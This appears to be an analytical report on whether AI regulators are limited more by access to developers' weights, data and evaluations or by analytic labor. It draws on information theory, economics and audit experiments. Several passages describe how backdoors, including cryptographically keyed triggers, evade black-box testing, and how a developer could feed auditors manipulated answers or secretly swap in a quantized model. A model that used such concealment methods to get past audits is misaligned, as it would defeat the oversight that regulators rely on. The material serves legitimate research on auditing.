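# Access to weights, data and internal results as the binding constraint on AI regulators

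## What AI regulators cannot see, and when missing information is the binding constraint

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all put duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws leave public officials to judge whether a model is dangerous and whether its developer does what it says it does. To judge this, officials need evidence about the model. They also need analytic labor, which is the reading, coding, testing and reasoning that people or AI systems do to turn evidence into findings.

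AI systems are lowering the labor cost of regulators' analysis, but most of the evidence sits on developers' own servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models, and least about systems that companies use only in-house. Some developers publish a great deal, and some of the secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. Even so, a regulator could soon have more analysts than it can use, all working from the same limited information. People disagree about whether that would hold the regulator back, or whether the available information contains far more than human readers have found in it.

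### How developers make a model, and what each step leaves behind

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. Every connection between units has a number, called a weight, that determines how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training sets the weights automatically.

A developer's staff and contractors first collect text, images and audio from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful or private material. During pre-training, the developer then runs billions or trillions of examples through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the model makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and many of these never leave the company.

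Post-training turns the raw model into something useful. The developer trains the model further on chosen examples, rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, and alternates between training and testing until it is satisfied with the results. Tests that a developer runs on its own model are called internal evaluations. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access, filters that block harmful requests, or tools that let it act on a computer. The company deploys the finished system to customers, its own staff, or both. Deployment records show which version ran, with what permissions, and what it did. The transcript of a single run contains the inputs, outputs and actions, as well as the model's written reasoning if the company keeps it. If something goes wrong, the developer's incident log records what its systems did before, during and after the failure.

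| Evidence | A question it helps to answer | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Did the model study material on dangerous pathogens, or did the developer's filters remove it? | The developer, and in part its data contractors |
| Checkpoints | When in training did a worrying behavior first appear? | The developer |
| Weights | Does the model have an ability that ordinary prompts fail to bring out? | The developer, or anyone at all if it has released the weights |
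| Internal evaluations | What did the developer know about a danger on the day it approved the release? | The developer; outside testers hold their own results |
| Deployment records | Which version is running now, with which safeguards? | The developer, and in part the businesses that build on the model |
| Incident logs | What did the system do, in what order, and when did staff notice? | The developer, and sometimes the victim has logs of its own |

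For models in public use, the developer's control over this information matters less than the last column suggests. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that outsiders learn about a released product whether or not its maker cooperates, because users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyse it. None of this happens with a model that only employees use. Such a model often runs with fewer safeguards than the public version and with wider permissions, for instance to read the company's code or to launch training runs. An official cannot ask about a model that nobody outside the company has heard of, a problem that the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes as one of "unknown unknowns".

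New laws in California and New York require large developers to send officials confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper stress that these are only summaries; the evaluation data, methods and raw incident logs stay with the company. Incident reports can also contain little detail. According to the Institute for Law and AI, SB 53 requires a developer to tell the state only four things: when the incident happened, why it meets the law's definition, whether internal use played a part, and, in a short plain description, what occurred.

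### Degrees of access

The terms for the kinds of access an outsider can have to a model come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which borrowed some of them from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets an auditor inspect or modify the model's weights and its internal activations, the signals that pass between units while the model works. The paper added the term outside-the-box access for information about how a company built and used the model, including training data, code, documents and internal evaluations.

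Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box audits, first because there are so many possible inputs. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them and has to guess which ones matter, so they can easily miss a backdoor (a behavior that appears only on a particular trigger). With white-box access, the auditor can also calculate which change to an input would push the model towards failure, or train the model a little further to see whether a dormant ability surfaces. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU law, Google said there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to source code, including input and output testing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Their own argument, though, is mostly about which techniques each kind of access permits, which doesn't show how many more faults auditors would find.

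Their summary of techniques shows that white-box access alone permits none of the methods that depend on training data, source code or the developer's findings. A regulator that obtained only a model's weights would still not know what the company's own tests had shown.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats model access, model information and evaluation time as separate things that a developer can grant or withhold. Model access ranges from none, through black-box and grey-box, to white-box. Information covers training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures, each at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive depth. For internal evaluations, the minimal version is the company's assertion about its results. OpenAI once gave such an assertion to METR, an organisation that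 tests frontier models, attesting that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The substantial version adds methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. Only the comprehensive version includes the full reports and the transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave.

Charnock and colleagues then combine access and information into three levels. AL1 pairs black-box access with minimal information, AL2 pairs grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 pairs white-box access with comprehensive information. In January 2026 they judged that developers could clearly provide AL2, and wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. They count the ability to train a model further on one's own data as grey-box access, whereas the 2024 paper reserves it for white-box, so the term "grey-box access" in an audit report tells readers little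 unless the report lists what the auditor was allowed to do.

Time matters most for the question of labor. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance with the AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues observe that extra information loses much of its value when the period is that short, because evaluators are unlikely to get through it. They assume a fixed staff, so extra time in their scheme is largely extra hours of expert labor. AI systems could supply a good part of that labor.

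An audit of a whole company needs more than a model and its papers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 kinds of evidence an auditor might use, including weights, checkpoint histories, system logs, board minutes, approval emails, records of computing use and interviews with staff. Only five of the 37 are public: the company's own publications, its regulatory filings, its employees' research papers, outside commentary and public user feedback.

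The same paper grades audits into four levels of assurance according to what an auditor could still miss. At the lowest level, auditors test for a few weeks and take company statements largely on trust. They can catch a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, but not an undisclosed training run. At the next level, months of work on direct evidence can expose a company that reported only its favorable results, but would still miss long-running concealment. An auditor could expect to find a hidden major training run only at the third level, with white-box access to every model and a detailed account of computing use, and Brundage and colleagues thought no one could do this before early 2027. They very loosely estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the lowest level and several million dollars a year at the top two. Automation might lower those prices, but it would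 not by itself move an audit up a level, because the levels differ in what the auditor gets to see as well as in effort.

### What makes a constraint binding

A regulator's binding constraint is the input whose increase would most improve its findings, given the current amounts of its other inputs. If four friends are assembling a wardrobe with one screwdriver, a fifth friend adds almost nothing, while a second screwdriver nearly doubles their pace. If they have ten screwdrivers, the number of people becomes the binding constraint.

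Whether missing information is the binding constraint depends on what the agency already has. An agency with three overworked analysts and a backlog of unread filings is short of labor. If it gets unlimited AI analysts, it may be short of evidence instead within a month, even if no developer has become more secretive. The answer also depends on the regulatory question, because extra labor may make up for missing evidence on one question and be useless on another.

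The definition is awkward to apply because an internal report and an hour of analysis have no common unit. A practical solution is to compare steps that a regulator could take, such as buying another $100,000 of computing or obtaining one more unpublished evaluation, and ask which would do more to correct a finding or make it more precise.

### The case for evidence and the case for labor

On one view, labor cannot replace evidence that a regulator lacks. However many times an AI system reads a developer's published safety report, it will not find a test that the company left out. Information theory formalizes this intuition. Brundage and colleagues argue that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Kwon and Casper argue that officials who receive only summaries of internal systems must take the company's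 description at face value. They contrast this with nuclear power, where the US regulator's inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

The opposing view is that regulators have never come close to using all the information they already have. Developers publish long documents, anyone can query their products, and the law increasingly requires structured disclosures, which are reports in a fixed format that machines can compare and process. People read only a fraction of this material, but AI systems could check every filing against every earlier one and against the product's behavior. OECD's *AI in regulatory design and delivery* describes regulators already using AI to target inspections and detect non-compliance. Cheap AI labor could also produce more evidence. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that developers' AI systems will run evaluations,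 compile transparency reports and monitor for incidents, which would weaken the complaint that such duties cost too much. This supports the opposing view, although developers still decide what to send regulators unless the law specifies it.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that as AI systems grow more capable, the main barrier to oversight shifts from secrecy to the gap between what the systems can do and what their overseers can understand. If this is right, disclosure alone will not be enough, because it can remedy secrecy but does not close that gap. The argument only partly supports the case for AI labor, however, since officials who cannot understand the model may also be unable to check the AI analyst that explains it to them.

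The two camps are partly describing different ways for a company to defeat its regulator. A policy brief from Mila, the Quebec AI institute, notes that firms can overwhelm officials with complex information or share only selected parts of what they have. More labor helps officials work through a large volume of information, but it can do little about selective sharing beyond noticing that something seems to be missing. Ordinary disclosure rules run into both problems. Institute for Law and AI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* observes that companies commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data and that many agencies lack the resources to hold them to account.

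A shortage of analytical labor, rather than of access, is more likely to be the binding constraint if analysts using only public or reported material reach a conclusion that the developer's own files later confirm, especially one that human readers had missed. An experiment in which extra testing achieved the same accuracy as deeper access would also support this view. Access is more likely to be the constraint if further analysis stops improving a finding and one unpublished record then overturns it, or if two companies with very different internal results could have filed the same report.

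Researchers differ on how far one input can replace another. Charnock and colleagues say that the aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable, because some backdoors remain very hard to find through black-box testing even when an evaluator has the entire dataset. They also say that richer information or deeper model access could partly make up for a short evaluation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the trade-off in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and found that access, data and computing can replace one another to some extent. Access mattered more for catching manipulation and lies, while data and computing mattered more for traditional fairness audits. I would give more weight to this measurement than to Charnock and colleagues' judgement, but the two are compatible if backdoors are a case where making up for limited access would take an impractical amount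 of the other inputs.

Computing power complicates the comparison because AI labor depends on it. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier warned at a panel that only those with tokens (the units of text that AI models process) and advanced chips can do the research needed to hold the labs accountable (Broadband Breakfast, *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, 2026). A regulator without either could receive every file it asked for and still learn little. Outside reviews also complicate the comparison, because a review team usually brings new people and tools into a company along with its new access. A discovery made inside is therefore not enough to establish which of these produced it.

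## Theory: what more analysis can draw from fixed evidence

The data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory (the mathematics of communication), formalizes the intuition that rereading cannot recover an omitted test. It is unclear how much of a regulator's work the theorem covers, because it assumes that the evidence stays fixed and sets an upper limit on what analysis can extract without showing how close a real analyst comes to that limit.

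### The data-processing inequality

Let X be a fact that a regulator wants to know, such as whether a checkpoint is dangerous. Y is the evidence that the regulator holds. Z is anything an analyst computes from that evidence, whether a one-line risk score or a thousand-page memo. The inequality is

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the amount of information one variable carries about another. It equals H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X before the analyst sees Y and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In words, an analyst's output cannot contain more information about the fact than the evidence it is based on.

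The result requires only that Z depend on X through Y alone. *Data Processing, Fano’s Inequality, Channel Coding Converse* (Venkataramanan, 2015) illustrates this with a source, a noisy observation of the source, and a processor that receives only the observation.

The proof is short. Xie, in *Data-processing, Fano*, a lecture at Duke University, splits the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two different ways, which must give the same total:

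I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The second term is zero because the analyst made Z from Y, so someone who already knows Y learns nothing more about X from Z. The last term is the information about X that the processing lost. It cannot be negative, so I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z).

Processing evidence sometimes loses no relevant information. The number of heads in a thousand tosses is just as useful for estimating a coin's bias as the full list of tosses. An AI system might similarly condense ten thousand pages of filings into one page that keeps everything relevant to a model's danger. That would save a regulator a lot of time, but the page could not contain more information about the danger than the filings did.

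### A report and a test

Suppose 30% of checkpoints of a certain kind are dangerous, and the developer publishes a reassuring report on 90% of the safe ones and 60% of the dangerous ones. The reports on dangerous checkpoints are reassuring either because the developer's tests missed the danger or because it left out the bad results.

Out of 1,000 such checkpoints, the 700 safe ones produce 630 reassuring reports and the 300 dangerous ones produce 180. A reassuring report therefore lowers the probability that a checkpoint is dangerous from 30% to 22% (180 of 810). Rereading the report doesn't change that probability, no matter who or what reads it.

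Suppose the regulator also obtains the result of an internal test that flags 90% of dangerous checkpoints (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of safe ones (its specificity), and that the test's errors are independent of the report's. Among the 810 checkpoints, the test flags 162 of the 180 dangerous ones and 63 of the 630 safe ones. A flag raises the probability of danger to 162 in 225, or 72%, and a clean result lowers it to 18 in 585, or 3%. An official who blocks any checkpoint that is more likely than not to be dangerous would approve all 810 based on the reports alone, but with the test results would block 225, of which 162 are dangerous.

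The initial uncertainty is 0.88 bits. The report removes 0.08 bits on average, and the test alone would remove 0.46. Fano's inequality, which Xie's lecture also proves, converts the remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate. For a regulator that has only the report and must call every checkpoint safe or dangerous, this minimum is about 24%. Believing the report is the best available rule, and it misclassifies 25% of checkpoints. Following the test misclassifies 10%.

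Assuming that the test and the report err independently overstates what the report adds if the developer writes it after seeing the test, which may well happen. Suppose the developer publishes a reassuring report about 94% of the time after a clean test and 56% of the time after a bad one. These rates reproduce the 90% and 60% above, so an outsider would notice no difference. But the report now depends only on the test result, so a regulator that has the test can ignore the report. The probability of danger is 79% after a bad test and 5% after a clean one, whether or not the report is reassuring.

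This is the best theoretical argument for access. The data-processing inequality applies to the developer's drafting as well as to the regulator's reading. The developer started with evidence containing 0.46 bits and passed on 0.08, so the regulator's analysts have only the 0.08 to work with, however many of them there are. The argument also holds without measuring information in bits. David Blackwell proved in 1951 that if one source is a garbled version of another, the original is at least as good for every decision.

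Still, the 22% figure comes from treating the report as a single word, reassuring or not. Real reports are long, and their details might separate some dangerous checkpoints from safe ones, so I(X;Y) for the full text could be well above 0.08 bits. Careful readers would get more of that information than careless ones. Nobody has measured I(X;Y) for a real safety report.

### Queries produce new evidence

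The theorem no longer applies when an analyst sends a model a new prompt, because the answer comes from the model rather than the existing file. The answer adds to the evidence and raises the limit on what the analyst can learn from it. Prompting is the simplest way to turn labor into information, and AI systems can write and grade prompts in very large numbers.

How much an evaluator gains depends on how rare the fault is. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a model that behaves safely except on certain trigger inputs. If a random test input is a trigger with probability ε, an evaluator needs 1/ε queries on average to see the fault once, and about ln(1/η)/ε queries to keep the chance of missing it below η. If one input in 1,000 triggers the fault, the evaluator needs 2,996 queries for a 95% chance of detection and 4,606 for a 99% chance, which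 an automated tester could easily run. If one input in a billion triggers it, a 95% chance of detection requires about three billion queries.

Triggers do the most damage when they are rare in testing but common in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its maker tests almost entirely without snow and then sells to someone in a snowy region. Let δ be the share of real-world inputs that are triggers, and L the extra harm on each one, so that δL is the gap in average harm between the unsafe model and a safe one. Srivastava proves that for an evaluator who draws m random test inputs, the expected error in the worst case is at least

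(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

When ε is one in 1,000, this floor is about 21% of the gap after 166 queries and just over 1% after 2,996. So for moderately rare faults, enough labor nearly removes the floor.

In Srivastava's worst case, the triggers are scattered at random, so every query has the same chance of hitting one and choosing queries cleverly does not help. Ordinary faults are not spread this way, and an experienced tester has some idea of where to look. The worst case better describes a backdoor hidden on purpose. Cryptography makes such a backdoor even harder to find. Srivastava describes a model that checks its inputs with a function that is practically impossible to reverse without a secret key, so only the holder of the key can produce triggers. After any feasible number of queries, an evaluator with black-box access does barely better than guessing. The proof assumes that the evaluator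 cannot run the function forwards either, because doing so would make the backdoor easy to find.

With white-box access, the number of samples needed no longer depends on how rare the triggers are in testing. The evaluator uses a probe, a program that inspects the inside of the model and predicts whether it has entered its unsafe mode. Srivastava shows that 18/(γ²e²) × ln(12/η) samples are enough, where e is the error the evaluator will tolerate, η is the allowed probability of exceeding that error, and γ is the probe's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. With a probe that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 62,000 samples suffice to estimate average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But these samples include inputs from real use, which the black-box evaluator in the comparison does not have, so some of the apparent advantage of seeing the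 weights comes from seeing deployment records.

Queries don't help outsiders study an internal checkpoint they cannot reach. Where they can send queries, researchers can measure how many make up for a given loss of access, as Goyal and colleagues did.

### Background knowledge raises the ceiling

Analysts also have background knowledge, B, that is not in the file. Their output depends on both Y and B, so the ceiling becomes I(X;Y,B). This can be much higher than I(X;Y), even when B alone gives no information about X.

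Xie gives an example with two fair coins. An observer who sees only the first coin learns nothing about the second. That changes if someone announces the total number of heads. Half the time the total is zero or two, which already reveals both coins. The other half of the time it is one, and seeing the first coin then reveals the second. Once the total is known, the first coin therefore gives half a bit of information about the second on average. Similarly, a developer's filing might give the length of a training run, and a power company's permit application might give the data centre's electricity use. Neither document shows how much computing the run used, but an analyst who has both could make a fair estimate.

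This point favors the labor side of the argument, because an AI system trained on much of the public internet has more background knowledge than any team of officials and can try far more combinations of documents. But once the analyst has combined everything within reach, the theorem's inequality still applies to the whole collection.

Background knowledge can also change the value of confidential evidence. In *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013) call two signals complements if each makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if each makes the other less valuable. The first coin and the announced total are complements. A test and a report that the developer derived from it are substitutes, and the report adds nothing for anyone who has the test. Because the change in value has to hold for every possible decision, many pairs of documents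 will be neither. So there is no general answer to whether better reading of public sources makes a developer's internal files more or less useful.

### Usable information

Mutual information measures everything an analyst with unlimited computing power could infer. Real analysts can infer less, sometimes far less. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. These carry as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded versions, because anyone with unlimited computing power could break the code, but a human reader can learn almost nothing from the coded ones.

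Their alternative measure begins with a set V, which contains the prediction methods that a particular analyst is able to use. The analyst assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that went to the true one. H_V(X) is the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve without the evidence, and H_V(X|Y) is the lowest it can achieve with the evidence. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

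I_V(Y→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y)

If V contains every possible method, usable information equals the mutual information I(X;Y). If V is smaller, processing can increase usable information, as decoding does for the intercepted messages, so the data-processing inequality fails. But for an analyst who starts from the correct base rate, usable information never exceeds I(X;Y), and computation can only bring it closer to that limit.

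The set V can be one specific language model, as in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026). The value of a filing then depends on which model the regulator runs, and an upgrade can make old filings more informative without any new disclosure. The paper also notes that the measure can be negative for a single case, when the model predicts worse with the input than without it. This happens for 250 of the 1,000 checkpoints in the example above. For the 180 dangerous checkpoints with a reassuring report, the probability the official assigns to the truth falls from 30% to 22% after reading the report, a loss of 0.43 bits. For the 70 safe checkpoints without a reassuring report, it falls from 70% to 37%.

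*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure an observer with limited computing can extract from data. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned to play better than any human without seeing any human games. By the classical measures it learned next to nothing, because everything it knew followed from the rules and a short training procedure. Finzi and colleagues think this conclusion is wrong. They add that epiplexity does not show whether the structure is useful for a particular task.

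AlphaZero could succeed because the rules of a game already determine which moves are good, so it only had to work them out. Some questions about AI models can also be answered by computation in principle, because a model's weights and the code that runs them determine its response to every possible input, apart from any deliberate randomness. Whether a model has a backdoor is one such question, although the computation may be infeasible, as it would be for a well-made cryptographic backdoor. A regulator that has just received a set of weights may therefore be limited mainly by a lack of labor and computing power.

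A published report, by contrast, does not determine the result of a test it omits, so no amount of computing can work out that result from the report alone. More analysis can help only if a clean result and an alarming one would have left different traces in other evidence the analyst can examine.

### Information and labor as inputs

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which means that one input replaces the other equally easily at every scale. Let F be the quality of a regulator's findings, L its analytic labor, and I the amount of evidence it has (from here on, I is a quantity of evidence and no longer mutual information). With equal weights on the two inputs, the function is

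F = (½I^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and it must be below 1 for them to be imperfect substitutes. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and economists call the inputs complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute. When ρ is positive, they are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

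| Evidence (I) | Labor (L) | Findings if ρ = −1 | Findings if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 2 | 100 | 3.92 | 32.57 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.99 | 57.32 |

At the start, with one unit of each input, neither constraint binds more than the other. Then AI makes labor a hundred times more plentiful. If ρ is −1, findings rise from 1 to 1.98. Doubling labor again would add only 0.01, while doubling the evidence instead would raise findings to 3.92. If ρ is 0.5, the same hundredfold increase in labor raises findings to 30.25. Doubling the evidence would then add about 8%, while doubling labor again would add nearly 90%. Evidence is therefore the binding constraint when ρ is −1, and labor is when ρ is 0.5, although the two regulators have identical inputs.

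Evidence becomes more valuable in both columns once labor is cheap. A second unit of evidence adds 0.33 to findings before the change and 1.94 after it with ρ at −1, and 0.46 before and 2.32 after with ρ at 0.5. A regulator with a hundred times the analysts has more use for a developer's files because it can now read them. Cheap analysis is therefore a poor argument for giving regulators less access, even if labor and evidence are substitutes. If ρ is positive, it is a better argument for spending on labor first.

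The data-processing inequality limits which case can apply. With ρ at −1, findings can never exceed twice the amount of evidence, however much labor the regulator adds, which is the kind of ceiling the inequality requires. With ρ at 0.5 there is no ceiling, and a regulator with no evidence and 100 units of labor would produce findings of 25. That makes sense only if labor includes querying models and fetching new sources as well as reading. Reading alone can look like the second case for a while if there is a large backlog or the material is hard to decipher, but the gains must eventually flatten out.

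Both sides can be right, but about different questions. A regulator can learn whether simple prompts defeat a public chatbot's safeguards by sending more prompts, so labor replaces access quite well. A regulator looking for contradictions among a hundred filings already has the evidence and needs people to read it. But a regulator that wants to know what a developer's own tests showed on the day it approved a release may need one particular file, in which case ρ is far below zero. General arguments about AI regulators tend to go wrong because each side has only one of these questions in mind.

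### Evidence from other kinds of research

Nobody has estimated ρ for a regulator, but economists have studied similar trade-offs. In *The Changing Economics of Knowledge Production*, Abis and Veldkamp (2021) examined investment firms, which combine data with analysts' labor to produce knowledge about markets. They used job postings and wages to infer how much data each firm had and how much the data contributed. Machine learning raised the exponent on data in their production function by 0.05, which in their model means that about 5% of the revenue from knowledge shifts from workers to the owners of data. If the same happens in regulation, most of the gain would go to developers, who own most of the data. However, Abis and Veldkamp assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1, so their study cannot show whether data and labor are complements or substitutes.

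A closer parallel is the debate about whether AI systems that do AI research could rapidly accelerate their own progress, or whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold them back. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labor at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, using changes in the ratio of computing to staff as wages rose relative to the price of computing. When they measured the non-labor input as raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that labor could easily replace it. When they measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor could not replace experiments. Both estimates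 rely on 27 observations and some rough guesses in the data, so neither deserves much confidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes, rather than estimates, that the tasks in AI research are complements.

The gap between the two estimates is a reason for caution in the debate about regulators. The same agency will seem to have plenty of evidence and too few analysts if evidence is counted in pages, but the opposite if it is counted in unpublished test results.

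Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay on the same debate, argues that intelligence can substitute for data. It predicts that AI researchers will invent learning methods that need no more examples than a human does, so a shortage of data will slow progress without stopping it. Part of the argument is that AI companies have unrestricted access to the setting in which their research systems work, and can study and correct each failure. Regulators lack that access, so the argument applies to them only on questions where they can check their own answers.

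Regulators cannot use Whitfill and Wu's method either, because it depends on market prices and confidential evaluations have no market. The remaining way to estimate the trade-off is to give evaluators different amounts of access and labor and compare what they find.

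## Experiments that trade model access against queries and computing

In an experiment published in November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho gave each simulated auditor a set depth of access to a model, a set number of queries and a set amount of computing, then scored its findings against the truth.

### From a trained probe to level curves

The simulated auditor is a probe, here a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor is allowed to see of the target model and outputs a finding. The researchers choose a question and a way to score the answers, train the probe on examples with known answers, and test it on examples it has not seen.

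They do this at every point of a grid with three axes: access, data (the number of queries) and compute (the number of adjustable parameters in the probe). The lowest level of access is the model's output alone. The next level adds the raw score behind the output or, for a language model, a summary of the word probabilities. Later levels add the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, beginning with the one nearest the output. Every combination gets 64 runs with different random draws.

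The last step is to draw curves through the combinations that earn the same score, like contour lines on a map. If a curve passes through one point with deep access and few queries and another with shallow access and many queries, then queries can replace access, and the curve shows how many more queries are needed to make up for shallower access. If the curve runs parallel to an axis, more of that resource doesn't improve the score.

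A regulator could not run this procedure on a closed model, because it requires full access and known answers. The scores are also lower bounds, since a better method might score higher with the same resources.

The score for estimates is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the estimate and the truth. An auditor who estimates two gaps as 0.10 and 0.30 when they are really 0.15 and 0.20 has an MAE of 0.075. The score for sorting honest answers from dishonest ones is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest answer a higher dishonesty score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. The share of correct verdicts also depends on the score above which the auditor calls an answer dishonest, so an AUROC of 0.9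 does not mean that 90% of verdicts are right.

### Fairness gaps

A model that approves 60% of one group and 45% of another has a fairness gap of 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding large gaps in some and penalising them in others. The auditor made 4 to 100 queries, half for each group, and used a probe with 500 to 200,000 parameters.

A larger probe cut the mean absolute error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone gave an accurate estimate.

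This is unsurprising, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor could even skip the probe and estimate the gap by subtracting one average from the other. With 50 queries per group, the standard error of that estimate is at most 0.10, and halving it takes four times as many queries.

Another kind of access, to the source of the test data, can soften that rule. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes audits in which the model's owner does much of the work and the auditor checks it. If the auditor can also choose the random inputs to the program that generates the test population, the number of draws falls to roughly its square root, for instance from 10,000 to 100, ignoring constant factors.

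In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) used real records to measure how much extra data auditors need when they have less access. One of their simulated audits looked for racial bias in a model that predicted which of about 26,000 people on parole in Georgia would reoffend. A table of right and wrong predictions for each group was usually enough, even after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy. Auditors who had individual records but no predictions had to train their own copy of the model from a description of its type and settings, which used up 70% of the records. More data could make up for the missing predictions, but these auditors needed about 160% more records to keep at least 90% of their estimates within the range that a full audit gave.

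Small samples could even mislead the auditor about the direction of the bias. When the model was slightly biased against Black defendants, more than 10% of the samples of 1,000 records pointed to a bias against White defendants. The table of predictions has a different weakness. The organisation under audit compiles it and could alter it, but Zaccour and colleagues' simulation assumed that the organisation was honest.

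All this assumes that the test inputs bring out the bias. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, tested language models on simulated decisions about court cases, credit, university admissions and medical questions. Their black-box test changed the gender or dialect in the input and compared the results. Their white-box test shifted the model's internal activations along a direction that represents gender or race, and measured how much the decision changed. For Llama 3.1's credit decisions, the black-box test found a gender gap of under 1%, and the white-box test found 5%. For convictions by Saul-7B, a model built for legal text, the black-box test found a racial gap of about 2.5%, and the white-box test found about 20%.

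However, when Cyberey and colleagues used inputs with stronger implicit gender cues, the black-box estimates rose towards the white-box ones. Better queries can therefore reveal some of the bias that ordinary queries miss. The white-box estimates are also uncertain, since Saul-7B's gap fell from 20% to about 5% when the researchers derived the direction for race from a different dataset.

### Manipulated answers

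A developer that wants to pass an audit can give false evidence. In Goyal and colleagues' next task, the developer receives a query about one input and returns the model's response to another. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and chose substitute inputs that were close to the real ones and produced the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

Auditors who saw only the prediction had an AUROC of about 0.50, however much data or computing they had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it keeps details that later layers discard. Together, these gains raised the average AUROC to only about 0.69, though that average includes auditors with very few queries. More queries helped up to about 100 per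 model, but only for auditors who saw more than the prediction. Larger probes rarely helped.

How much access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In another, less careful version, the researchers used the nearest input with the opposite prediction as the substitute. Most of these substitutes had raw scores close to zero, which indicates low confidence, so an auditor with access to the raw scores caught nearly all of them.

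The score of 0.50 is weaker evidence against black-box audits than it appears, because the probe judges one answer at a time, from a model absent from its training data. Extra queries in this task only add training examples from other models, so the probe still cannot compare a suspect model's answers with one another. A real auditor could send many related queries and look for contradictions, but the experiment does not measure how well that would work.

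There is a similar result for language models, this time with many answers from the model being tested. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied providers that secretly swap a model for a quantized version, which stores the weights less precisely and costs less to run. They trained text classifiers on 10,000 samples from each version. The classifiers identified the correct version 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing, although an earlier study with the same set-up had reached about 98% for models from different families. Word probabilities gave a much stronger signal, but the auditor needs a trusted copy of the original model to use them, and they vary slightly with hardware and software.

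### Lies by language models

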